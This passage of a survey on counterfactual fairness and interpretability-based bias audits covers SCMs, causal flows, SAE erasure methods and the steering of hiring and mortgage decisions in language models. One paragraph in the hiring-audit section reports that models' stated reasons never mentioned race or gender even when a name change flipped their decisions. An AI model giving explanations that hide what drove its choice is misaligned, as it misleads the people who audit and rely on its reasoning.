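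Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, used SCMs to give a precise definition. With A for the sensitive attribute, X for the other observed attributes and U for the background variables, a predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every person and every alternative value a′,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The left side is the prediction with the attribute at its actual value, and the right side is the prediction with the attribute changed to a′. Both sides use the same person's data, so the definition compares people with themselves rather than with similar members of another group.

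Their main example is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In a numerical version, two groups (A = 0 and A = 1) are equally large, and aggressiveness U has mean 0 and variance 1. Preference for red is X = A + U, and the accident rate is Y = U. One driver in this version has A = 1 and X = 1.5.

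1. Infer the background (abduction). Since X = A + U, this driver has U = 0.5.
2. Change the attribute (action). Set A to 0.
3. Recompute (prediction). The driver's preference for red becomes 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, and the insurer's model makes a new prediction from it.

If the insurer leaves race out and predicts accidents from X alone, the best linear formula is 0.8X − 0.4, which gives this driver 0.8 in reality and 0 in the counterfactual. If the insurer uses both variables, the best formula is X − A, which gives 0.5 both times. Leaving race out therefore makes the price depend on race. This result holds only for this graph. If discrimination also gave race a direct effect on Y, the formula that uses both variables would be unfair too.

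Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the attribute does not influence. In many datasets few observed variables qualify, but the inferred background variables do. The researchers tested this on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam. They assumed that race, sex and a hidden variable, "knowledge", all affect the scores, and that knowledge is independent of race and sex. The typical error was 0.873 for a predictor that used everything, 0.894 for one without race and sex, and 0.929 for one that used only the inferred knowledge.

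Changing the students' race in the fitted SCM changed the outputs of the first two predictors. Changing sex had little effect because the fitted links from sex to the scores were weak. These findings depend on the assumed SCM, which treats any average difference between racial groups as an effect of race on the scores and never as a difference in knowledge. Kusner and colleagues argue that every method that claims to extract "fair" latent components needs causal assumptions of this kind. Making an encoder's coordinates independent of race is not enough to determine what a person's record would have been under another race.

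### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

Suppose managers at a company rate each employee's promotion prospects with a number X between 0 and 1, and the company promotes everyone rated above 0.5. Let U be assertiveness, spread evenly between 0 and 1 among both men (A = 0) and women (A = 1). In the first model, managers reward assertiveness in everyone. In the second, they reward it in men and penalise it in women.

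| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Rating if A = 0 | X = U | X = U |
| Rating if A = 1 | X = U | X = 1 − U |
| Inferred U for a man rated 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| His rating had he been a woman | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Decision at the 0.5 cutoff | Promoted either way | Promoted only as a man |

Both models produce the same data, because ratings are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for each sex. Even an impossible experiment that assigned sex at random would give the same results under both, with half the men and half the women promoted. Yet the 0.5 cutoff passes the audit under the first model and fails for almost everyone under the second, because a person rated above 0.5 as one sex would have been rated below 0.5 as the other.

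The averages don't show this because, in the second model, the change harms half of the people and helps the other half. Kusner and colleagues define fairness person by person because of this possibility. They also concede the drawback that structural equations are generally unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable. Nobody can observe the same person's rating both as a man and as a woman, and the two models differ only in how those two ratings are paired.

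This is another identifiability problem, like the rotated hiring factors. The pairs (A, X) and (A, U) have the same distribution, so a method that looks for independent factors cannot distinguish them. Having colleagues independently rate each person's assertiveness might help, because the second model predicts that these ratings would correlate positively with men's promotion ratings and negatively with women's.

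### Monotone mechanisms

Without such measurements, an analyst can settle the matter by assuming that X rises with U for both values of A. This rules out the second model. It also fixes every counterfactual, because each person must keep the same rank:

x* = F⁻¹_{a′}(F_a(x))

F_a(x) is the share of group a with a value of at most x, and F⁻¹_{a′} gives the value at that rank in group a′. Suppose women's test scores are normally distributed with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and men's with mean 60 and standard deviation 5. A woman who scores 60 is one standard deviation above the women's mean, so her counterfactual score as a man is 65.

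De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, argue for this condition using an example similar to the two-model one. They compare it with an assumption in epidemiology that rules out "defiers", people whom a risk factor would protect from disease. They add that its suitability depends on the context. It is often reasonable for a risk factor such as smoking. But for assertiveness at work, the second model describes a familiar complaint about how managers treat women, and an audit that assumes monotonicity would rule out that complaint in advance.

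### Causal normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is a neural network that turns data into simple random noise and can turn that noise back into data. Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and Valera (2023) structured such a network to match an SCM in *Causal normalizing flows*. The observed variables are ordered with causes before effects. Each noise term depends only on its own variable and earlier ones, and increases with its own variable.

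One of their examples is the chain x₁ = u₁, x₂ = 2x₁ + u₂, x₃ = 3x₂ + u₃. For a case with values (1, 3, 10), running the flow forwards gives noise terms of (1, 1, 1). To find what would have happened if x₁ had been 0, the analyst changes u₁ to 0, keeps u₂ and u₃ at 1, and runs the flow backwards. The result is (0, 1, 4), so the change carries through to both later variables.

The method assumes that:

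- the mechanisms are smooth and invertible,
- no variable causes itself through a loop,
- the noise terms are independent, so no hidden factor affects two observed variables,
- the analyst knows at least the causal order.

Under these assumptions, any two models of this form that fit the data have the same noise terms, apart from a separate rescaling of each. The known causal order removes the ambiguity in Hyvärinen and Pajunen's percentile construction by leaving only one way to order the variables.

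The guarantee also clarifies what changing one coordinate means. The independent factors here correspond to the noise terms, and changing the noise term for sex changes everything that sex influences. If a coordinate instead follows an observed attribute, changing it while holding the other attributes fixed tests only the direct effect. An auditor who finds a coordinate labelled "sex" needs to know whether the other coordinates represent noise terms or observed attributes.

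The guarantee can fail for attributes with two values. If a cause varies continuously, a smooth and invertible mechanism cannot switch from rising to falling, because its slope would have to pass through zero. A switch from man to woman has no intermediate values, so the mechanism can reverse, as in the second model. A flow fitted to the promotion data would give the man rated 0.9 a counterfactual rating of 0.9 whichever model was true.

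#### The German Credit audit

Javaloy and colleagues applied their flow to the German Credit dataset, in which borrowers are labeled as good or bad credit risks. They grouped seven features into four blocks with assumed causal relations and audited classifiers for dependence on sex. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for logistic regression and support vector machine (SVM) classifiers.

| Inputs to the classifier | Logistic regression | SVM |
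|---|---|---|
| All features | 72.28 | 76.04 |
| All except sex | 72.37 | 76.80 |
| Only features that sex does not influence | 59.66 | 68.28 |
| Noise terms, except the one for sex | 73.08 | 77.39 |

The noise terms kept the useful information that the third option discarded. The SVM that used them had a counterfactual unfairness of 0.00 and an accuracy of 69.75%, compared with 2.78 and 71.00% for the SVM that only left out sex. The difference in accuracy is small given the variation between runs.

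The score of zero is weak evidence about real borrowers. The same flow produced the classifier's inputs and the counterfactuals used to test it, and by design a counterfactual change of sex leaves the other noise terms unchanged, so the classifier would have scored zero even if the assumed graph had been wrong. The unfairness measure, as Javaloy and colleagues write it, also averages positive and negative differences, so it would be zero under the second promotion model even though nearly everyone's decision depends on sex.

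The researchers could check counterfactuals against the truth only in simulations, where their flow was usually at least as accurate as the alternatives. They warn that hidden common causes or a wrong graph can make the estimates inaccurate, and that training does not test whether the noise terms are independent. They say users should validate the method, for instance with experimental data. *Learning Causal Normalizing Flows from Incomplete Data via Observed-Data Likelihood* (2026) extends the approach to records with missing entries, which are common in audits, but it still relies on the causal assumptions.

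### Counterfactual images

Ranks make sense for a single number such as a test score, but X-rays have thousands of pixels and no natural order from lowest to highest. Invertibility alone does not determine the counterfactual either, because a mechanism could rotate the noise by a different angle for each group without changing the distribution of images.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues replace rank with optimal transport, which maps one distribution onto another while moving points as little as possible on average. Their mechanism turns noise into images this way, with movement measured by squared distance. Such a map never includes a rotation of the noise. If the noise is independent of the image's causes, and the distributions have no gaps and cover convex regions, the map is unique, and they prove that it determines the counterfactuals. The true mechanism must also minimize this distance,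 which image data alone cannot confirm.

One test of the theory used ellipses of different shapes. Given one point on an ellipse and its angle, a model had to predict where the point would have been at every other angle. An earlier flow model had an average error of 607%. The new method reduced the error to 0.76%, though a version without optimal transport also did well, at 2.30%.

The researchers then changed the recorded sex, race, age or disease in real chest X-rays and checked, among other things, whether a classifier recognised the new value. When they changed race, the classifier's AUC for race differed from its AUC on real images by 0.05 percentage points, compared with 8.64 for an earlier method. An auditor could run a diagnostic model on the original and altered X-rays and compare its predictions. But an altered image that is classified as a Black patient's X-ray may still differ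 from the X-ray this patient would have had if they were Black, and De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues say that classifier checks like this one are not evidence of causal validity.

### Bounds when the counterfactual is not identified

An auditor who doubts these assumptions can report a range. Suppose a model shortlists 60% of men and 40% of women, and no hidden factor is associated with both sex and the decision. Then 60% of all applicants would be shortlisted if they were men, and 40% if they were women. The share who would be shortlisted only if they were men is between 20% and 60%. At 60%, the other 40% would be shortlisted only if they were women, so everyone's decision would depend on sex. In the promotion example, the range is 0 to 50%.

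Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, automated this for more complicated graphs:

1. An algorithm finds the causal graphs that are compatible with the data, and the analyst removes those that conflict with background knowledge.
2. For each remaining graph, a sampler draws thousands of possible hidden-variable distributions and sets of equations that fit the data. They prove that hidden variables with a limited number of values are enough. For four two-valued observed variables, 17 values suffice.
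3. Each draw gives a value for the fairness measure, and the middle 95% of these values form the reported interval.

One analysis of COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending, divided each gap between groups in the rate of high scores into three parts. The direct effect runs straight from the protected attribute to the score. The indirect effect runs through things the attribute influences, such as prior convictions. The spurious effect comes from common causes of the attribute and the score.

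For race, the spurious effect was between 0.235 and 0.277, meaning that African-American defendants were about 23 to 28 percentage points more likely to receive a high score for reasons other than an effect of race. The direct and indirect effects were exactly zero, but only because the chosen graph had no causal path from race to the score. With both set to zero, the spurious effect must equal the ordinary gap between the groups, which was 0.254. The interval is narrow because the data allow a precise estimate of that gap, and the gap is classified as spurious only because of the graph. On this graph, COMPAS also satisfies Kusner and colleagues' definition with respect to race.

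The other intervals were much wider. For defendants over 30, being under 30 would have directly raised the chance of a high score by between 3 and 45 percentage points. The interval for the spurious effect of age ran from −26 to +32 points, and the one for the indirect effect of sex from −2 to +17. Rho and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about sex. Their intervals also depend on how the sampler draws the possible models, so they aren't guaranteed to cover every model.

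*Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (Kher et al., 2025) describes the vast majority of cases as non-identifiable and instead seeks a single answer, by training the model to choose the counterfactual closest to the facts. For the man rated 0.9, that would favour 0.9 over 0.1. This choice matches intuition, but it would clear the managers in the second model, so an auditor who uses it should also report the range.

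### Can sex or race change while all else stays the same?

All these methods treat sex or race as a variable with its own arrows to hobbies, grades and careers. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) object to this in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*. Structural causal models assume modularity, which means an analyst can alter one mechanism without changing the others. If a graph has arrows from sex to career objectives and to choice of university department, modularity implies that sex would remain the same thing if either arrow were removed.

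Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that no such "Sex-On-Its-Own" exists, because these social patterns are part of what sex means in our society. They compare sex to being Catholic, which consists of certain beliefs and practices and is not a separate fact that causes them. By the same reasoning, it makes little sense to ask what a woman's résumé would look like if she were a man and everything social about her stayed the same.

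The objection applies equally to a latent coordinate for sex. More data or a stronger identifiability theorem would not answer it, because it concerns what the coordinate could mean. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) concludes that researchers must specify what a social category is before they can discuss its causal effect. It also describes Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's alternative, "constitutive models", which diagram the practices, beliefs and relations that make up a category. These models could help people argue about whether a practice is discriminatory, but they do not provide a counterfactual prediction to compare with the real one.

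Kusner and colleagues had already offered a partial reply. They consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes, and they treat a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible alone even if nobody could make them all together. This makes the counterfactual more concrete, but the auditor must then list the changes, and different lists can give different results.

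#### Following only some paths

Path-specific effects let an auditor change the attribute along some causal paths and hold others fixed. Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where women applied more often to competitive courses. Suppose a woman applied to a course that admits 25% of women and 30% of men with her record, and as a man she would have applied to one that admits 60% of men with that record. Changing her sex along every path raises her chance of admission by 35 percentage points. Changing it while holding her choice of course fixed raises her chance by 5 points, which is the part due to how the course treats women.

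This avoids having to imagine her whole life as a man. It still assumes that the arrow from sex to choice of course is separate from the arrow from sex to admission, a kind of separation that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject. Someone must also decide which paths are acceptable, since that cannot be determined from the data.

#### Changing only the signal

An auditor can avoid the dispute by changing something that clearly can change on its own, such as the name on an application. Kusner and colleagues describe this as an intervention on "race perception", one aspect of race. Paired-name tests of language models work this way. The auditor doesn't need a theory of how the applicant's life would have been different, because the auditor changes only a few words. But the test doesn't measure disadvantages that had already affected the application's contents, through schooling or previous jobs.

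Changing a coordinate inside a network is more like changing an applicant's name than changing their sex, because it alters what the model has inferred about the applicant but not the applicant's history. The network's own layers determine how the change affects the prediction, so the auditor can compute the new prediction exactly without guessing at unobservable mechanisms. The two promotion models show why this test is narrower. The company's cutoff uses only the rating, so an auditor who examined it would find no dependence on sex under either model, even if managers had penalised assertive women when they wrote the ratings. The auditor also has to know what the coordinate represents, as the rotated hiring factors showed.

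## Audits of language models that make decisions about people

Researchers have combined these steps on language models that classify biographies, screen job applicants and approve mortgages. In each case they located information about gender or race inside the model, changed it, and compared the model's decisions before and after.

### SHIFT: removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. The classifier's inputs were activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could score perfectly by recognising gender alone.

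A gender probe trained on these data would also have been a profession probe, because the two labels always agreed. Marks and colleagues' method, SHIFT, replaces the missing labels with human judgement:

1. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rewrite the activations at many points in the model as features.
2. For each feature, the researchers estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if they set that feature to zero. They use gradients for this, because rerunning the model for every feature would take too long. The 67 features with the largest effects remain.
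3. A person reads the texts that activate each feature most, along with the words whose probabilities change when it is removed, and decides whether the feature is relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated language in women's biographies.
4. The researchers set the irrelevant features to zero. They can then retrain the classifier on the same biased data.

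The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The "agreement with gender" column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, counting "nurse" as "woman" and "professor" as "man". A classifier that ignores gender would score 50%.

| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy in the worst group |
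|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The four groups are the same size, so the first row implies that the original classifier was right about 99.3% of male professors and female nurses, but only 24.5% of female professors and male nurses. After SHIFT, the figures were 92.5% and 84.5%.

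The retrained classifier mostly did not relearn gender, even though gender still predicted the training labels perfectly. In Belrose and colleagues' experiment with biographies, however, refitting after erasure widened the gap between women and men again. The results may differ because SHIFT edits many layers of the model, while the refitted classifier in their experiment could still use any gender information left in the final representation.

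Marks and colleagues abandoned a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. Raters scored the most influential features in this task at an average of 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, and the most influential neurons at 36.0. Cammarata's more favourable estimate was for neurons in Qwen3-32B, a much larger language model than Pythia-70M.

The experiment has two weaknesses as a template for audits. Marks and colleagues knew that gender was the unwanted cue, so the experiment doesn't test whether a person would have noticed an unexpected one. They also didn't try the simpler method of averaging the activations for other texts about women and for other texts about men, then removing the difference between the two averages.

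### What later benchmarks found

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with SAEs specialised for a narrower range of text. Accuracy for profession rose from 88.5% to 90.2%, and worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5%. After retraining, the two kinds of SAE gave almost the same results.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turned SHIFT into an automatic test of SAEs, with a language model in place of the human judge. The score is

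S = (A_after − A_before) / (A_best − A_before)

A_before and A_after are the biased classifier's accuracy before and after the removal, and A_best is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. The formula gives the original experiment a score of (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes an adapted version of the test, called spurious correlation removal, in a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs. For most types of SAE, the score fell as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. The researchers suspect feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary may spread gender over more features than the test removes. But scores still fell with dictionary size when they removed more features. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, generally improved with size on Gemma-2-2B but had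 no such advantage on the smaller Pythia-160M.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) then tested the score. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features, and added an ideal SAE built to contain the true features. The ideal SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 features removed, the correlation between the score and the SAEs' true quality was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the score.

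Marks and colleagues measured the classifier's accuracy directly, so their result does not depend on this score. Problems with the score are more likely to affect comparisons between SAEs. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello used a score of this kind to compare their more identifiable SAEs with ordinary ones, and found that theirs were worse at removing a spurious cue, so their result is weak evidence against identifiability.

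### Hiring decisions under realistic instructions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview applicants for IT jobs. They used 111 real résumés and changed only the names and pronouns, to signal that the applicant was a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate, and the researchers averaged the results over the four.

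With a simple prompt, the interview rates of Black and White candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points in all four open models. Adding a company's name, its locations and a description of its culture from its careers page widened the gap in Mistral Small 24B from 2 to 11 points. Across all models and settings, the largest gap was 12 points, and the gaps consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Deleting the passages about diversity from the company description made little difference.

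The gaps also depended on the format of the answer. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to give reasons first, and returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The stated reasons never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed. An auditor who relied on the model's explanations would therefore have missed the bias.

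#### Setting race and gender to a midpoint

Karvonen and Marks edited the activations of the four open models as follows:

1. They ran each model on a separate set of synthetic decision scenarios and averaged the activations for each group at each layer.
2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction u for race and another for gender.
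3. For each direction, they calculated the midpoint b between the two groups' average positions.
4. While the model read a résumé, they replaced every activation v, at every layer, with v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u, making this correction for both directions.

If the average activations for White and Black applicants lie at 6 and 2 along the race direction, the edit moves every activation to the midpoint, 4, regardless of the applicant's name. This removes all variation along that direction, as LEACE does. In preliminary tests, setting the position to 0 instead badly damaged the Gemma-3 models.

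The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all. It also worked when the résumés had no names but listed an alumni group at either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White university, such as Georgetown. A college can also signal prestige or region, but the race direction came from scenarios unrelated to colleges, so its success suggests that the models had inferred race.

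The table shows the average interview rate under realistic prompts and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Model | Interview rate, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.7% → 32.9% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 79.6% → 79.3% | 75.7% → 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 83.1% → 86.7% | 77.3% → 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 53.5% → 67.0% | 73.2% → 69.5% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to correcting bias, but this cannot fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B. Closing a gap of 12 points by raising the lower group's rate to match the higher one would raise the average by 6 points. The average rose by 13.5, so the edit must also have raised the rate for the group that already had the higher one. An employer who adopted the edit would change how many people get interviews as well as who gets them.

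The gap's disappearance is good evidence that the decisions used information along these directions. Repeating the edit with random directions would be a useful control.

Karvonen and Marks also explored whether an auditor could have predicted the bias. They ranked SAE features by their estimated effect on the yes-or-no answer, using the simple prompts under which the models looked fair. Models with more race and gender features near the top tended to become more biased under realistic prompts. The researchers drew no firm conclusion because they had few models and many ways to run the analysis. Their attempts to predict which anti-discrimination instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

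### Equal mortgage approvals with different activations

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) wrote 1,500 pairs of short mortgage applications and had Gemma-3 12B, which Karvonen and Marks had also tested, approve or deny each one. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with White Americans. The model's decisions showed no gap between the two groups.

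The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black-associated names and 27.27% of those with White-associated names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the White-associated name and 10 in favour of the Black-associated name. These counts give a 95% margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points for the gap in approval rates, so the experiment could have missed only a small gap. The model's confidence in its decisions was also about the same for both groups at every credit score level.

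#### Internal differences across layers

For each layer l, Tripathy and Buckmann calculated the average difference between the activations for the two applications in a pair:

μ_l = average of (h_Black − h_White)

Here h is the vector of activations at the last token, where the model produces its decision. The length of μ_l grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this as the model amplifying a racial signal and then suppressing it just before answering.

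At both layer 24 and layer 46, μ_l was about 1% of the size of the activations, so its growth between those layers largely reflects larger activations overall. Language models commonly rescale their activations after the last layer, which could account for part of the final drop.

#### Steering the decisions

Activation steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs. Tripathy and Buckmann added αμ_l to the activation h to push an application towards the average for Black-associated names, and subtracted αμ_l to push it the other way. They tried values of α from 5 to 40 on 100 pairs of applications.

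The model had approved 32 of the applications with White-associated names. Pushing the activations for these applications towards the average for Black-associated names in layers 18 to 24 turned almost all the approvals into denials at α = 40. The same push had little effect in early or late layers. However, vectors taken from late layers worked when Tripathy and Buckmann added them at layer 24, and the vector from layer 46 reversed every approval at α = 10. They conclude that the late-layer signal remains relevant to the decision. But the layer 46 vector is longer than layer 24's own, and they report no adjustment for length, so the same α gives a stronger push.

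The effect was asymmetric, as steering rarely turned a denial into an approval, whichever name the application had. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this as a directional bias, in which the model links the signal for Black-associated names with denial. But any large disturbance might make this model deny applications. An auditor could test this by steering approved applications with Black-associated names towards the White average. If these also became denials, this second explanation would be more likely. Tripathy and Buckmann included this condition in their design, but their description of the result is ambiguous.

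The pattern also varied between models. In Qwen2.5-14B, which likewise showed no gap in its decisions, steering worked best on applications with Black-associated names and in later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering made the answers incoherent before it reliably changed any decisions.

#### Placebo tests

Any change of name alters the activations somewhat, so Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the procedure with pairs whose names came from the same racial group. The resulting vectors were much shorter, and adding them reversed far fewer approvals.

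This is good evidence that the model encodes something that distinguishes the two lists of names, but weaker evidence that this information has a special influence on decisions. The placebo vector was shorter than μ_l, and the researchers multiplied both by the same values of α and report no rescaling, so the placebo was also a weaker intervention. A stricter test would use placebo vectors of the same length as μ_l.

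### Why the sparse autoencoders found no race feature

Tripathy and Buckmann then looked for the racial signal in SAE features. They used public SAEs for Gemma-3 12B with about 16,000 features each, at layers 12, 24, 31 and 41. For each feature, they regressed its activation on the applicant's group, controlling for financial details and county. The features with the largest group differences had no apparent connection with race.

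They offer two explanations. The model may spread information about race over many features, each of which changes too little to stand out, or the dictionaries may be too small to contain a feature for race. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's finding that larger SAEs recover rarer features supports the second explanation, and an auditor could test it by repeating the search with a larger dictionary. The auditor could test the first by training a classifier on many features together and measuring how well it predicts race.

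The signal may also have been lost in the part of the activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct. In Marks and colleagues' SAEs, this part accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance. A difference of about 1% in size corresponds to roughly 0.01% of the squared length, so an SAE could omit it with almost no increase in its training loss.

The way researchers select features may matter too. Karvonen and Marks ranked features by their effect on the decision and found some related to race and gender. Tripathy and Buckmann ranked them by how much they differed between groups, which favours features with large activations whether or not they influence the answer. The two studies also used different prompts and SAEs, so comparing them doesn't show whether feature selection explains the different results. Whatever the reason, an auditor who relied on the SAE search alone would have missed a difference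 that simple subtraction revealed.

### Does information that only steering brings into play count as bias?

Tripathy and Buckmann argue that auditing outputs is not enough, because a model can pass such an audit while keeping racial associations that can change its decisions. The argument against calling this bias in the deployed model is that reversing most approvals takes a larger change in the activations than any applicant's name produces. Replacing a White-associated name with a Black-associated one moves the activations by μ_l on average, so the matched pairs are a steering experiment at α = 1, and 1,478 of the 1,500 decisions stayed the same. Reversing almost all the approvals with layer 24's own vector took α = 40, a push equal to about 40% of the size of the activations. By the definition that separates encoded from used information, the model encodes race in this task but hardly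 uses it.

Karvonen and Marks's edit was much smaller than the mortgage edit. It moves the activations for an average case from their synthetic scenarios by half the distance between the two groups, and it removed a gap already present in the decisions. Their result is therefore direct evidence of bias in ordinary use, while the mortgage result is evidence of what could happen if the activations changed greatly.

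One reason to take the mortgage result seriously is that the equal approval rates come from a single short, uniform prompt. Associations that don't affect a model's decisions in one setting can affect them in another. Gemma-3 12B itself looked fair on Karvonen and Marks's simple hiring prompts but became biased when they added a company description. A bank that tested it only on short applications could miss a gap in approval rates that appears with longer ones.

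However, steering would have predicted that hiring bias poorly. In the mortgage study, steering the model towards the Black average led to denials, but the same model favoured Black candidates for interviews. These results do not contradict each other, because the tasks differ, but they suggest that an auditor cannot infer from a steering experiment on one task which group a model will disadvantage on another.

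Tripathy and Buckmann propose that regulators could require developers to show that adding demographic vectors at the most sensitive layers does not systematically alter outcomes. Without a limit on the size of the vectors, a model could fail simply because it encodes what names signify. Auditors could instead report the smallest scaling factor α that changes decisions, and the result for random vectors of the same length. If decisions change near α = 1, the model probably uses the attribute. If they change only at much higher values, and random vectors also change them there, the result mainly reflects the model's general stability. An intermediate result is a reason to test more realistic cases before deployment.

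### Sparse features compared with simple directions

Karvonen and Marks, like Tripathy and Buckmann, got their main results from differences between group averages, which can be computed without an SAE. Fuentes and Mueller used the same method to find the direction for a user's apparent expertise. These choices fit the finding by Kantamneni and colleagues that SAEs had no advantage over ordinary probes for known concepts across 113 tasks.

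According to Chanin's summary of that research, SAE probes also did worse than plain logistic regression when labels were scarce or contained errors, or when the test data differed from the training data. Auditors often work under these conditions. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) cite a similar finding from Google DeepMind that SAEs were worse than linear probes at recognising harmful intent in unfamiliar data.

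Capturing one concept often takes several features, which is part of the difficulty. Chanin tested a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 features on attributes such as profession. Classifiers limited to the single best feature averaged 72.2% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for those that could use five.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, found that SAE probes also performed poorly on artificial data built so that every true feature was a fixed direction. At least some of the problem must therefore lie in how SAEs learn, so these weaknesses do not prove that models lack sparse features.

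An auditor might try to combine the methods by using an SAE to break down a steering vector, the difference between two groups' average activations, into features. Bărbălau and colleagues cite research by Mayne and others that found two obstacles. Steering vectors don't resemble the activations that SAEs train on, and they can contain negative amounts of some features, which ordinary SAEs don't allow. For example, a vector that runs from men to women may combine more of a "female" feature with less of a "male" one, and the SAE cannot represent the decrease.

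Simple directions depend on good contrasting examples. These are easy to make for names, because an auditor can change the name and leave everything else alone. In Marks and colleagues' training data, however, the men were all professors and the women were all nurses, so removing the average difference between men and women would have removed information about profession too. SHIFT could separate gender from profession because people judged the SAE features one at a time. SAEs can therefore help even with a known cue, if an auditor cannot collect examples in which the cue varies independently of the right answer.

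#### Select-and-project

Bărbălau and colleagues combined SAE features with a simple direction to reduce gender bias in CLIP, the model that matches images to text. A user of such a model might search a photo collection for a "violent person" and get mostly men. The method, select-and-project, works on the vectors that CLIP produces for images:

1. Take a set of images labelled by gender and find the 16 SAE features whose values differ most between women and men.
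2. Train a logistic regression to predict gender from these 16 features.
3. Use its weights to add up the features' encoder vectors, meaning the directions the SAE uses to detect each feature. The result is a single gender direction v.
4. Remove the part of every image vector x that lies along v, which gives x − v(v·x)/(v·v).

The third step keeps information that the two genders share. Bărbălau and colleagues suggest that a feature for women represents "human and female", and one for men "human and male". Setting both to zero would also remove human characteristics such as hair. When the weights have opposite signs, the shared part cancels, leaving mostly the difference between the genders.

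The measure of unfairness was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the gender mix of the first 500 search results and that of the whole collection. If a collection is half women and the results are 70% women, the divergence is about 0.08. For the celebrity photographs, a second measure was how well hair colour could still be identified from the edited vectors in the group with the worst results.

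| Method | Unfairness, celebrity photographs | Worst-group AUC, hair colour | Unfairness, FairFace photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.114 | 0.755 | 0.130 |
| SAE features set to zero | 0.260 | 0.521 | 0.057 |
| Direction from an ordinary probe | 0.146 | 0.754 | Not reported |
| Select-and-project | 0.079 | 0.752 | 0.048 |
| Gender removed from the search text (OrthoProj) | 0.071 | Not reported | 0.340 |
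| BendVLM | 0.019 | Not reported | 0.010 |
| Select-and-project with BendVLM | 0.010 | Not reported | 0.008 |

Select-and-project was fairer than setting features to zero on both collections, and it preserved almost all information about hair colour. It did slightly worse on the celebrity photographs than OrthoProj, which edits the search text and needs no SAE. On FairFace, however, OrthoProj made the results much less fair than making no change. BendVLM adjusts the search text for each query, using labelled images that match it. It was far better than select-and-project alone on both collections, and combining the two gave the lowest scores.

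Bărbălau and colleagues argue that their direction is better than an ordinary probe's because it can use only the 16 selected features, which leaves less room for cues that accompany gender. However, the ordinary probe is a weak comparison. Linear erasure requires the groups' averages to become equal, and removing the direction of the probe's weights does not guarantee this. Removing the difference between the averages would have been a harder test for the SAE, because it does make them equal.

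Select-and-project also needs a new SAE for every model. Its third step handles only attributes with two values, so an auditor could not yet use the full method for race in FairFace, which has more than two racial categories.

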